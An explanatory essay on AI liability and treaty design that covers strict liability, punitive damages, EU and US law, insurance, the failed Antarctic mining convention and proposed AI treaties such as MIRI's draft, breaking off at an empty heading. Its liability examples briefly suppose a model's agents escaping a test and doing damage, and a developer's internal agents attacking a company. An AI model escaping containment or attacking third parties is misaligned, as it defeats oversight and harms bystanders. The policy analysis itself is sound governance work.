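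Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers create risks for other people. He proposes strict liability, so that developers pay even when nobody can prove carelessness, and disagrees with three other writers who had described tort law as a gap-filler until legislators pass proper regulation. By February 2026 his proposal also included compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026).

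Strict liability alone doesn't help with a disaster that bankrupts the developer. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the harm done, after smaller accidents related to the larger danger. Suppose Heron's agents escape a test and do $100 million of damage before anyone stops them. If the same carelessness could have caused a trillion-dollar disaster, a court would make the developer pay for that risk too, while it still has the money.

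The developer worth $50 billion shows how this would work. The expected harm beyond its assets is 1% of $950 billion, or $9.5 billion. If a near miss has a 25% chance of happening first, punitive damages of $38 billion would make the developer expect to pay that amount:

$9.5 billion / 0.25 = $38 billion

The developer could just about pay this. If a near miss had only a 10% chance, the damages would have to be $95 billion, which it could not pay. The method therefore works fully in this example only if near misses are at least 19% likely (9.5/50). The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges in a post that the method has no effect on a danger that gives no warning, and that liability can't easily deal with races, in which one laboratory's progress leads others to be less careful. Nobody could sensibly make the first laboratory pay for its rivals' accidents.

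Juries would also have to estimate the risk of a disaster that never happened. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil suggests asking what a reasonable person would have estimated, given the information the developer had or should have had. Experts could help a jury choose a figure within a reasonable range. But if one expert puts the chance of disaster at 1% and another at 0.01%, the damages in the example would be $38 billion by the first estimate and $0.38 billion by the second. Evidence from an information threshold might narrow that range, since the jury could see what the developer and the regulator had estimated before release.

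American courts would resist such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of more than nine times the actual harm would rarely be constitutional. An award of $38 billion for $100 million of harm would be 380 times the harm. Legislators could authorise larger awards, but they could not override a constitutional limit by statute.

A developer could also try to prevent near misses without making disasters less likely. For example, it could train Heron to avoid causing small, visible losses while leaving the chance of a large escape unchanged. Weil accepts this objection in a comment under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and answers that punitive damages should depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. This adjustment is right in principle, but the jury would have to estimate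 another quantity that nobody has measured.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because a developer captures only some of the benefits of its model. If Heron helps thousands of researchers find new medicines, most of the value goes to others, but under strict liability the developer would pay for all the harm it causes. The developer might then keep a useful model off the market. In a negligence case, a court can consider those wider benefits when deciding what care was reasonable.

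Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A memo that warns of a danger may become the best evidence against the company that wrote it, and a developer worried about lawsuits might decide not to test whether Heron helps novices. He concludes that liability must be combined with advance regulation, in which a government body or neutral experts check that developers investigate properly. An information threshold would address this problem by making the trial compulsory. Liability would still give the developer a reason to be careful about dangers outside the required tests, although the developer would remain reluctant to record them.

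### European law from December 2026

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate liability law for AI, the AI Liability Directive. It would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made proof easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

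The revised Product Liability Directive partly overlaps with operator liability. It applies to products that reach the European market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files caused by a defective product, without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a company doesn't disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer therefore has less to gain from keeping poor records than under ordinary negligence law.

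The directive's defence for undiscoverable defects matters a great deal for untested technology. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country has excluded this defence. The standard is what the field as a whole could have known, so Heron's developer couldn't rely on its own ignorance. But if nobody could have found the danger, the victim bears the loss, even though liability was supposed to cover that case. The Antarctic convention was stricter, since it excused unforeseeable natural disasters but not unforeseeable faults in an operator's own equipment.

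Companies can't claim under the directive, and it applies only to products put on the market or into service. A European business attacked by a developer's internal agents, as Hugging Face was in July, would probably have to rely on national law. The victims of a pathogen could sue under the directive, but they would have to show that Heron was defective and that it had contributed to the attack. A court can presume either point if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

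### American bills and the insurance market

In September 2025 Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A Rhode Island bill from the same year came closer to Weil's proposal. It would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the model, if the model did something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it. This would have protected bystanders, who never agreed to the developer's terms and could not have chosen a safer model.

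Neither approach ensures that a developer can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether insurers could make frontier developers safer. It builds on a proposal for strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow group of catastrophic accidents. Exclusive liability would make the developer alone responsible for paying, as nuclear law does with the reactor owner, and a limit would cap the loss insurers have to plan for.

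Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, but a catastrophic loss could far exceed an AI company's cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss.

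Compulsory cover would give insurers some control over releases. An insurer could refuse to cover Heron until it saw better tests, and the developer would then have to wait, as it would under an information threshold. The insurer would lose its own money if it accepted weak evidence, which is an advantage over an auditor that the developer pays. But if the policy had a $10 billion limit, the insurer would lose the same amount in a $10 billion accident as in a $1 trillion one, so it would have little reason to spend money on preventing the larger accident in particular. It could also refuse cover because it lacked data, even if a regulator considered the information adequate. A legislature would then need to decide whether the state should offer cover.

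### Whether approval should protect the developer

Suppose a public institute finds the information on Heron adequate, a separate official judges the model safe enough, and its release then causes a disaster. The developer could reasonably argue that it did everything the law required. If a court can still make the developer pay damages, the long approval process gave it only permission to take the risk.

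Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give an economic argument for protection. Courts sometimes wrongly blame companies whose designs were safe, and the risk of such mistakes can stop useful projects. Suppose a safe system has a 5% chance of an accident that no reasonable precaution would prevent. If a court would wrongly find the company negligent 20% of the time and award $40 billion, the company expects to lose

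0.05 × 0.2 × $40 billion = $0.4 billion

The company would abandon a project that offered it $0.3 billion in profit, even if the project were worth $3 billion to society. It would go ahead if a regulator had examined the design and declared it safe, and if this finding ended liability.

Regulators make mistakes too. In the model, full protection from liability after approval would make sense if regulators never approved unsafe designs. If they sometimes do, the best rule depends on whether an unsafe project is still worth having without extra precautions. If it is, approval should end liability. If it is not, approval should only reduce the damages owed, which would deter some unsafe projects without deterring safe ones. The authors think full protection might suit vaccines and other medicines but not aircraft.

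In American law, whether regulatory approval protects a manufacturer from lawsuits depends on the product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a medical device blocked a patient's claims. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that FDA approval of a drug's label did not block such claims. The device statute expressly overrides state requirements, while the drug statute has no such provision for prescription drugs. A legislature that requires approval for AI should therefore state in the statute whether approval blocks lawsuits, instead of leaving the question to judges.

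The argument for full protection from liability is weaker for a model that could cause a catastrophe. Schwartzstein and Shleifer deliberately leave out companies that can't pay for the harm they do. The developer worth $50 billion already escapes liability for 95% of its expected harm, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Removing its liability for the remaining 5% would leave it with almost no financial reason to worry about dangers that the regulator missed.

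Protection from liability would also fit poorly with an information threshold, because Heron could be adequately tested and still be unsafe. Some American proposals would still reward disclosure with such protection. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from certain lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, provided the developers publish specified information about the models. This may encourage openness, but an accurate description of a model does not help a patient harmed by the model's mistake.

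The Antarctic convention, CRAMRA, took a middle course by excluding from "damage" any environmental impact that the institutions had assessed and judged acceptable. If they had approved a drilling site knowing that it would crush a small area of moss, the company would owe nothing for the moss. The company would still be liable for effects that nobody had foreseen, so it would owe compensation if the drilling unexpectedly poisoned a seal colony.

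That rule would need to be adjusted for AI, because the harm would mostly fall on people. An official can accept damage to a patch of moss on the public's behalf, but it would be unfair to make one hospital bear a loss because an official had decided that the benefits to everyone else justified it. Approval could protect Heron's developer from punitive damages over a risk that the regulator had examined and accepted, but leave it liable for compensation. The developer should lose that protection if it withheld a test result that would have changed the regulator's decision.

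## Why some of these treaties never entered into force

None of the 19 signatories to the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (CRAMRA) ever ratified it, so no company ever had to pay damages under it or wait for adequate information under its Article 4. New Zealand, which keeps the treaty's official records, notes on its status page for the convention that entry into force "is not expected to occur". In June 1988, 33 states signed the Final Act, a record of the negotiations, and Waller (1989), in *Death of a Treaty*, counts them as signatories. The convention itself was open for signature separately, from November 1988 to November 1989.

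### What Article 62 demanded

Twenty states took part in the last negotiating session as Consultative Parties, the members of the Antarctic Treaty that vote on its decisions. Under Article 62, CRAMRA would enter into force 30 days after 16 of them had ratified it or otherwise consented. The 16 had to include five developing and eleven developed countries, and had to include every state needed to set up all the convention's institutions for every part of Antarctica.

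The last condition was the strictest because the Regulatory Committee for an area had to include any state that claimed the area, along with the United States and the Soviet Union, which had made no claims but asserted a basis for making them. Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom all claim territory, so the convention needed all nine states to join. If Australia stayed out, no committee could consider a permit for the Australian sector, which covers about 42% of the continent.

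CRAMRA also had too few signatories among the twenty states that counted toward its entry into force. Rothwell (1990), in *The Antarctic Treaty System*, points out that if Australia, France and New Zealand all refused, 17 of the twenty would remain, enough to reach the target of 16. But only 14 of the 19 signatories were among the twenty. The other five, Czechoslovakia, Denmark, Finland, South Korea and Sweden, had attended the last session without a vote. Belgium, India, Italy and West Germany never signed. They could have joined later, but CRAMRA would have needed at least two of them as well as all 14 signatories that counted.

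### The arithmetic of nine vetoes

Suppose each of the nine indispensable states ratifies with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that all nine do so is

0.95<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.63

or 63%. If each has a 90% chance, the result is 39%. A rule that accepted any 16 of the twenty would be much easier to satisfy.

| Chance that each state ratifies | Chance that all nine indispensable states ratify | Chance that at least 16 of the twenty ratify |
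|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 63% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 39% | 96% |
| 80% | 13% | 63% |

On the usual classification, six of the twenty countries were developing countries. Adding the quotas for developing and developed countries to the nine vetoes lowers the 63% only to about 62%.

Each of the nine states would have had to be almost 99% likely to ratify for there to be a 90% chance that all of them would. If only two states had been required, 95% each would have been enough. A treaty on models like Heron that required only the United States and China to ratify would therefore be much more likely to enter into force than CRAMRA was, if each country were 95% likely to ratify.

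Governments don't decide independently. If all nine copied one another, and the group had a 95% chance of saying yes, the chance of success would be 95% rather than 63%. Copying also makes refusals cluster, as they did in 1989, but the later refusals matter less because under this rule one is enough to block the treaty.

Rothwell reports a legal argument that a determined group of states might still bring CRAMRA into force without the three claimants. He thought it would be a "test of international law" whether they had succeeded.

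### How Australia and France came to refuse

Both countries had joined the consensus that adopted the text in June 1988. France was the first to object. In April 1989 its prime minister, Michel Rocard, said the convention only pretended to establish strict control over mining. According to Waller, Rocard was not yet asking for a ban and thought new negotiations could greatly improve the text. The explorer Jacques-Yves Cousteau had been campaigning against the convention, and his foundation collected a million signatures in France.

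The Australian government was divided. Gareth Evans, the foreign minister, and Graham Richardson, the environment minister, had favoured signing because they thought regulated mining was better than unregulated mining. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Australia Advocates `Wilderness' Status for Antarctica*, Paul Keating, the treasurer, opposed signing because the convention would undermine Australia's territorial claim and deny it royalties from minerals there. The opposition parties called for a ban on mining, and in early May the Senate passed a motion against the convention.

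On 22 May 1989 the Australian Cabinet decided not to sign CRAMRA. The official statement, PM Transcripts' *Protection of the Antarctic Environment* (1989), conceded that CRAMRA was "very much better than no protective regime of any kind", but said that Australia would seek a treaty that banned all mining in Antarctica.

Prime Minister Bob Hawke also gave a legal reason, recorded in PM Transcripts' *Transcript of Joint News Conference with Senator the Hon Gareth Evans QC* (1989). CRAMRA did not allow reservations, by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty, so Australia could not sign and add that it would never allow mining. Evans said that the government would have had to announce in advance that it would always use its veto, and that this conflicted too much with the convention's basic idea.

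Australia could have signed quietly and then objected whenever anyone asked to open an area. But future governments would have had to keep objecting, and Hawke wanted to say publicly that Australia opposed all mining.

New Zealand supported ratification for longer. Christopher Beeby, the New Zealand official who had chaired the negotiations, criticised Australia's decision in July 1989. According to the June 1989 newspaper report *Crusader claims Ice support*, Cousteau had already predicted that New Zealand would change its mind. Its prime minister, Geoffrey Palmer, set ratification aside in February 1990. Cousteau had less success in Washington, where he lobbied officials and senators in September 1989 but did not change the government's position.

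### Oil spills, green votes and sovereignty

Legal scholars writing at the time disagreed about the causes. Waller lists politics and ambiguities in the text among them, but considers growing international concern for the environment the main one. Blay and Tsamenyi (1990), in *Australia and the Convention for the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, examine both economic and environmental reasons for Australia's refusal. Rothwell reports that some governments suspected Australia and France of reacting to the electoral power of green parties. He thinks New Zealand's later decision partly answers those doubts, because the country had done so much to negotiate the convention.

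The oil spills of 1989 are the most familiar explanation for why CRAMRA never entered into force, but they were not enough by themselves. The Argentine supply ship *Bahía Paraíso* ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula in January and leaked fuel near penguin colonies. In March, the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska, which Hawke mentioned twice at his news conference. Yet Argentina signed CRAMRA about seven weeks after its own ship ran aground, and China, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Japan signed after the Alaskan spill.

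Explaining the reversals by green votes has a similar problem. *Ice convention 'closes a gap'* (The Press, 1989) quotes a polar scientist, Dr Wilkniss, who attributed the second thoughts about CRAMRA partly to the success of environmental parties in Australia and Europe. The timing fits, since polls in France gave Green candidates as much as 17% before the European elections of June 1989, and green independents had won the balance of power in Tasmania nine days before the Australian Cabinet met. But Britain continued to support CRAMRA even though British Greens won about 15% of the vote in the same European elections. They won no seats, so perhaps the government felt safe ignoring them.

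The Australian press reported Keating's objections in November 1988, before either spill, so the spills can't have caused them. But his objections alone don't explain the outcome, because the five other claimants also had sovereignty to protect and all five signed.

The most plausible account combines these causes. Keating gave the opponents a powerful ally in the Cabinet when few other ministers agreed with him. The accidents and the elections then made refusal popular, and France's change of position meant Australia would not be alone. Evans called the French position "a relevant factor" in his change of mind. Rothwell notes that most experts in the 1980s still thought Antarctic minerals were not worth extracting, so by refusing, Australia gave up no income it could count on.

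### Too strict or too permissive

The governments that refused CRAMRA thought it was too permissive, as did the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), an alliance of more than 200 environmental groups. According to Waller, ASOC complained that Article 4 did not define "adequate" or "informed judgment". The coalition also wanted the Commission to be able to overrule a committee that issued a bad permit.

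Better drafting could have fixed those faults but would not have satisfied critics such as ASOC and Greenpeace, which both argued that no agreement that allowed mining could adequately protect Antarctica. A state that took this view would have rejected the agreement however well its information threshold was designed.

Beeby thought the critics had misread the convention. He described it as a "total and timeless prohibition" that lasted until all the parties agreed otherwise, and he called Australia's alternative an "unachievable utopia". He was right that any member could veto the opening of an area, but members would have faced pressure to agree whenever a friendly government asked. Supporters of a ban are in a stronger position because they don't need to find fault with each proposal.

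No government is on record as refusing CRAMRA because it was too strict, but a stricter text would not necessarily have succeeded in 1988. When the Consultative Parties met in Paris in October 1989, the United States and Britain both opposed the plan for a wilderness reserve. The parties avoided the choice by scheduling two more meetings, one on comprehensive environmental protection and the other on the liability protocol that CRAMRA required. Every government could accept the 1988 compromise when its diplomats agreed to it. A year later, two governments whose participation was essential no longer accepted it, and two others still would not accept a ban.

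### The ban that replaced it

The compromise moved towards the ban within two years. On 4 October 1991 the Consultative Parties adopted the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources, except scientific research. The United States had hesitated until the negotiators added a way for a dissatisfied state to leave.

The Madrid Protocol's entry rule was stricter than CRAMRA's because all 26 states that were then Consultative Parties had to ratify it. If each had independently been 95% likely to ratify, the chance of all 26 doing so would have been only 26%. Small doubts about each state can therefore make failure likely, but this calculation can't predict the result without a good estimate of those doubts. All 26 states did ratify, Japan last, and the protocol took effect on 14 January 1998. By the mid-1990s there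 was hardly any organised demand for Antarctic mining, and few governments had a reason to refuse.

Article 25 makes the ban hard to lift. At present, all the Consultative Parties would have to agree. From January 2048, any of them can call a conference to review the protocol. The conference could adopt a change by a majority of all parties, including at least 20 of the 26 original Consultative Parties. The change would take effect only if three-quarters of the Consultative Parties ratified it, including all 26 original ones, so each of those 26 could still block it.

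The ban must also continue until a binding system is in force for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. States would have to negotiate another agreement like CRAMRA before anyone could mine.

The ban on mining in Antarctica does not expire in 2048, although people often say it does. Parties can use the exit clause that the United States wanted only if a review conference adopts a change and that change has not taken effect three years later. Any party may then give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect after two more years. If a conference adopted a change in 2049, the first state could leave in 2054.

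The exemption for research is a more immediate weakness. According to the introductory note in *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, the parties recognised long ago that some geological research uses methods "virtually indistinguishable" from those of prospecting. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that Russia has claimed credit for most of the marine surveys of East Antarctica's possible oil and gas, which may amount to 70 billion tons. A ship's operator can describe a survey as science and still produce the maps that an oil company would want.

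Part of the information threshold survived in the new treaty. While campaigning for the ban in June 1989, Hawke proposed that states also agree not to undertake other activities in Antarctica without enough knowledge to judge whether they were environmentally sound. Article 3 of the protocol requires states to plan and conduct their activities based on enough information to assess their impacts in advance and make informed judgments about them. This wording is close to CRAMRA's, but it lacks the sentence that explicitly forbids an activity until the information is available.

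A state that wants to build a large research station, for example, must circulate a draft environmental assessment to the other parties and give them a chance to discuss it. The wait can't last more than 15 months. The other parties can't veto the station, so the state decides whether it knows enough. Governments probably wouldn't have accepted a stricter rule for their bases, which already existed, unlike mines.

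### The liability annex

Like CRAMRA, the 1991 protocol left liability for later. The negotiations took 12 years, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Liability for environmental emergencies in Antarctica*, and ended in 2005 with an annex on environmental emergencies such as oil spills. Under the annex, an operator that causes an emergency must respond to it, or pay the cost of the response if it fails to act. CMI's *Working Paper on Liability for Environmental Emergencies in Antarctic Waters* (2023) notes that the annex does not cover payment for other damage, such as a dead penguin colony.

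According to British notes on the *Liability Annex*, all 28 Consultative Parties that adopted it must approve it before it takes effect. *Negotiation, adoption and domestic implementation of the annex on liability* (Ferrada and Caldera, 2024) reports that only 19 had done so by December 2024. Under a two-thirds rule, 19 approvals would have been exactly enough to bring the annex into force for the states that had approved it. The United States would not have been bound, since it still had not approved the annex in September 2025.

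Only approvals by the 28 states whose approval is required count toward bringing the annex into force. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, records in its entry *Annex VI to the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* that Türkiye, which was not one of the 28, approved the annex in October 2025.

Nobody has led a campaign against the annex. Ferrada and Caldera attribute the delay to the cost of responding to emergencies, a perception that the annex is inadequate, and the low priority that many governments give to Antarctica. Even a willing government can be slow. South Africa approved the annex in 2013 but made it part of domestic law only in 2022. Ten of the 19 have already adopted national rules in anticipation, so some operators may face similar duties at home even if the annex never takes effect.

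### Other treaties that stalled

Five other instruments help test whether CRAMRA failed mainly because of its entry rule. Four of them concern liability. The Lugano Convention of 1993, a Council of Europe treaty, would make operators of dangerous activities strictly liable for harm to people, property and the environment. The 1999 Basel protocol covers damage from hazardous waste shipped between countries, and the 2003 Kiev protocol covers industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers and lakes. The hazardous cargo convention, adopted in 1996 and revised in 2010, would pay for accidents involving chemicals and other dangerous goods at sea.

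The fifth is a 2013 amendment to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea. It would prohibit listed kinds of marine geoengineering, starting with ocean fertilisation, except for research that passes an assessment and receives a permit. It would require governments to do part of what the 2010 decision on geoengineering only invites them to do.

The table sets these beside treaties that took effect. The counts for the stalled treaties date from 2023 to 2025.

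| Instrument | Consent needed | Consent obtained | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAMRA (1988) | 16 of 20 named states, including nine indispensable ones | None | Superseded in 1998 |
| Lugano Convention (1993) | 3 states, at least 2 of them Council of Europe members | None | Not in force |
| Hazardous cargo convention (1996, revised 2010) | 12 states, including 4 with large merchant fleets, and 40 million tonnes of relevant cargo a year | 8 states | Not in force; takes effect 18 months after the conditions are met |
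| Basel liability protocol (1999) | 20 states | About 12 | Not in force |
| Kiev liability protocol (2003) | 16 states | 1 | Not in force |
| Antarctic liability annex (2005) | All 28 Consultative Parties that adopted it | 19 | Not in force |
| London Protocol geoengineering amendment (2013) | Two-thirds of the parties, about 36 | About 6 | Not in force |
| Vienna nuclear liability convention (1963) | 5 states | Reached | In force since 1977 |
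| Antarctic environmental protocol (1991) | All 26 Consultative Parties | All | In force since 1998 |
| Supplementary nuclear compensation convention (1997) | 5 states with a large total reactor capacity | Reached | In force since 2015 |
| Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur protocol (2010) | 40 parties | Reached | In force since 2018 |
| Arctic fisheries agreement (2018) | All 10 signatories | All | In force since June 2021 |

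The Lugano Convention is the clearest evidence that requiring few ratifications is not enough to bring a treaty into force. It needed only three, but none of the nine states that signed it ratified it. Industry and insurers were worried because the convention set no limit on an operator's liability and covered a very wide range of businesses. In 2004 the European Union adopted its own directive on environmental damage, which lets public authorities make polluters clean up but gives injured people no right to compensation. Governments that wanted to act on pollution then had an easier way to do so.

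An accident may prompt governments to sign a treaty but do little to make them ratify it, as happened with the Kiev Protocol. In January 2000 a dam at a gold-processing plant in Romania burst and released cyanide, which flowed into Hungary and killed huge numbers of fish in the river Tisza. Governments negotiated the protocol in response, and 24 of them signed it, but only Hungary, which had suffered most of the damage, ratified it.

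The Basel protocol has a similar pattern. Most of its parties are developing countries, which have reason to fear imported waste. The large industrial exporters, whose companies would bear much of the liability, have not joined. If eight more developing countries joined, the protocol could enter into force without the exporters, but it would bind few of the companies it was meant to deter.

Reporting requirements, as well as cost, have delayed the hazardous cargo convention. Companies that receive dangerous cargo would pay into a compensation fund, so each government must identify those companies and count what they import. Many states that joined the 1996 version did not report these figures, so nobody could show that the cargo condition was met. The 2010 revision requires states to report when they ratify and simplifies the rules for packaged goods, which had been the hardest to count.

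### Why other treaties took effect

Any of the ten signatories could have blocked the Arctic fisheries agreement by not ratifying it. If each had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all ten would do so would have been 60%. But the agreement took effect less than three years after it was signed. No signatory had a fishing fleet to withdraw from the area, and each gained a say in what would happen if the ice retreated and fish arrived. CRAMRA also regulated an industry that did not exist, but two governments whose ratification was essential would have had to accept a principle their voters disliked.

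A treaty can impose liability and still enter into force, as the nuclear treaties show. The Vienna convention, like American nuclear law, makes reactor operators liable but allows a cap on what they owe, so the companies that would pay got something valuable in return. Even so, the convention took 14 years to get the five ratifications it needed.

The 1997 nuclear convention took 18 years to enter into force, partly because it required five states whose reactors had a combined thermal capacity of at least 400,000 megawatts, which five small countries could not reach. The United States ratified in 2008, and Japan met the remaining requirement by joining in 2015. The condition delayed the treaty but ensured that it would cover a substantial part of the industry from the start. The Basel protocol has a simpler rule, so it could enter into force sooner but accomplish less.

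A treaty that needs very few ratifications can also fail if the states whose participation matters most object. A 1962 convention on nuclear-powered ships needed only two ratifications, one of them from a state that licensed such ships. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had most of these ships, objected to the convention's coverage of warships, and it never took effect.

The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur protocol, on damage from genetically modified organisms, needed 40 ratifications and got them in under eight years. It requires much less of governments than the Lugano Convention does. Each party must be able to require operators to respond to damage to biodiversity, but can largely decide for itself how to handle compensation claims. The protocol's success is good evidence that states will ratify a flexible liability treaty, but not that they will ratify a strict one.

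### Which explanations survive

The number of ratifications required does not explain the failures well on its own. The Lugano Convention needed only three and never entered into force, while the Arctic agreement needed all ten signatories, the Antarctic protocol needed all 26 Consultative Parties, and both succeeded. A demanding rule matters when a state whose ratification is required has a serious objection or simply never gets round to ratifying. Australia and France objected to CRAMRA, whereas the liability annex is still waiting for states that have not got round to it. Requiring fewer ratifications would probably have helped the annex, but it would have helped CRAMRA much less, because a mining treaty that Australia and France rejected could not have settled who might drill in the areas they claim.

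Strictness alone doesn't explain which treaties entered into force either. Australia and France rejected CRAMRA for being too permissive, then supported a complete ban. Among the liability treaties, the costs to industry seem to matter more. In all these cases, governments whose consent mattered preferred an available alternative. Australia could campaign for a ban while an existing moratorium continued, European governments could rely on their own directive, and a country that exported hazardous waste could keep its existing law.

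Two amendments to the London Protocol support this explanation. Both need acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and both are far short of that. One, adopted in 2009, would let countries export carbon dioxide for storage under another country's seabed. Governments in northern Europe had storage projects waiting, and in 2019 the parties agreed that states could apply it provisionally, before it entered into force. The other amendment, on geoengineering, has had no comparable group of governments that needed it for a project.

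An AI treaty would start from a less favourable position than either Antarctic treaty. The Consultative Parties had urged restraint on mining since 1977, so nobody was drilling while governments argued about CRAMRA. This moratorium was not a treaty, and when a reporter asked Hawke what would happen if it collapsed, he replied that every strategy had risks and that Australia had time. Companies can train and release frontier AI models while governments take six or eighteen years to ratify a treaty, so a state that dislikes the treaty can get what it wants by waiting.

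Negotiators could reduce that advantage by having states apply an AI treaty provisionally from the day they sign. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on world trade after the Second World War, never formally entered into force, but governments applied it provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. A state can usually end provisional application by giving notice, however, and some constitutions restrict what a government may apply before its legislature agrees. Provisional application would work best for duties that officials can carry out under existing law, such as sharing test results, because a government that had no legal power to hold back Heron would not gain it by signing the treaty.

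## Proposed AI treaties that would forbid development until it is shown safe

Researchers and campaigners, rather than governments, wrote the main proposals for a treaty that would forbid dangerous AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. MIRI's leaders argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like present methods. Scholefield and colleagues review other proposals and end with their own Conditional AI Safety Treaty. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broad convention with a separate protocol on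 safety. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a much shorter draft.

| Proposal | Trigger | What it forbids | What would lift the ban | Who decides | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training, or 10<sup>23</sup> of further training for an existing model | Training above the trigger, and research that advances towards superintelligence | Still open; suggestions include an established consensus on safety methods | A council of the United States and China, each with a veto | No number of ratifications given |
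| Scholefield and colleagues | A computing threshold that AI safety institutes would set | Further development of a model that poses unacceptable risk | Evidence that convinces the institutes | The institutes, with states enforcing any pause | No clause |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A judgment that a system's risk is unacceptable | Developing the system anywhere | Adequate safety and control mechanisms | A council of states, with advice from a scientific commission | No clause; a core group could start |
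| Miotti | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Developing, possessing or using systems above the trigger | "Compelling evidence" that an international agency can safely build human-level AI and superintelligence | The agency | 60 days after the second ratification |

These bans are mainly safety conditions, so conclusive proof that Heron was dangerous would not lift any of them.

### Training limits and inspectors in the MIRI draft

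If Heron took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, it would be at a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit. That limit was already low when MIRI published the draft in November 2025, because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it by the middle of that year. Under the draft, people could keep using those models. The draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended.

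Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need permission. The developer's government would report the run in advance and supply the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the site. As written, the rule applies in every member country, so a Chinese or American inspector could stop a French hospital from training a model on medical scans. A technical body could exempt fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, but either the American or the Chinese government could veto the exemption.

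Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Smaller groups could stay outside. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second at full speed, so a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take them

10<sup>24</sup> / (1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds

or about two years, and five years at a more realistic 40% of full speed. Someone with a legal set of unmonitored chips would therefore find it very slow to break the main limit.

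The limits would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in just over four years a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could produce a model that would take 10<sup>26</sup> today. The draft therefore also forbids research that would make general-purpose models more capable, and would have inspectors check that permitted runs use only methods from an approved list.

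The proposal leaves the conditions for ending the ban open to debate. It suggests a strong research field with a years-long record of solving safety problems, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might add further conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. The council could change the agreement only if both the United States and China agreed, so either country could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

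The same veto can also weaken the agreement. If someone discovered a much more efficient way to train models, the head of the technical body could lower the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. A member could also leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to agree to that. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

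MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once, and it sketches a possible path in six stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems every year, and warn each other before major training runs. Next they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. The full agreement would apply only at the fourth stage. The last two stages are solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

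### When the safety institutes cannot tell

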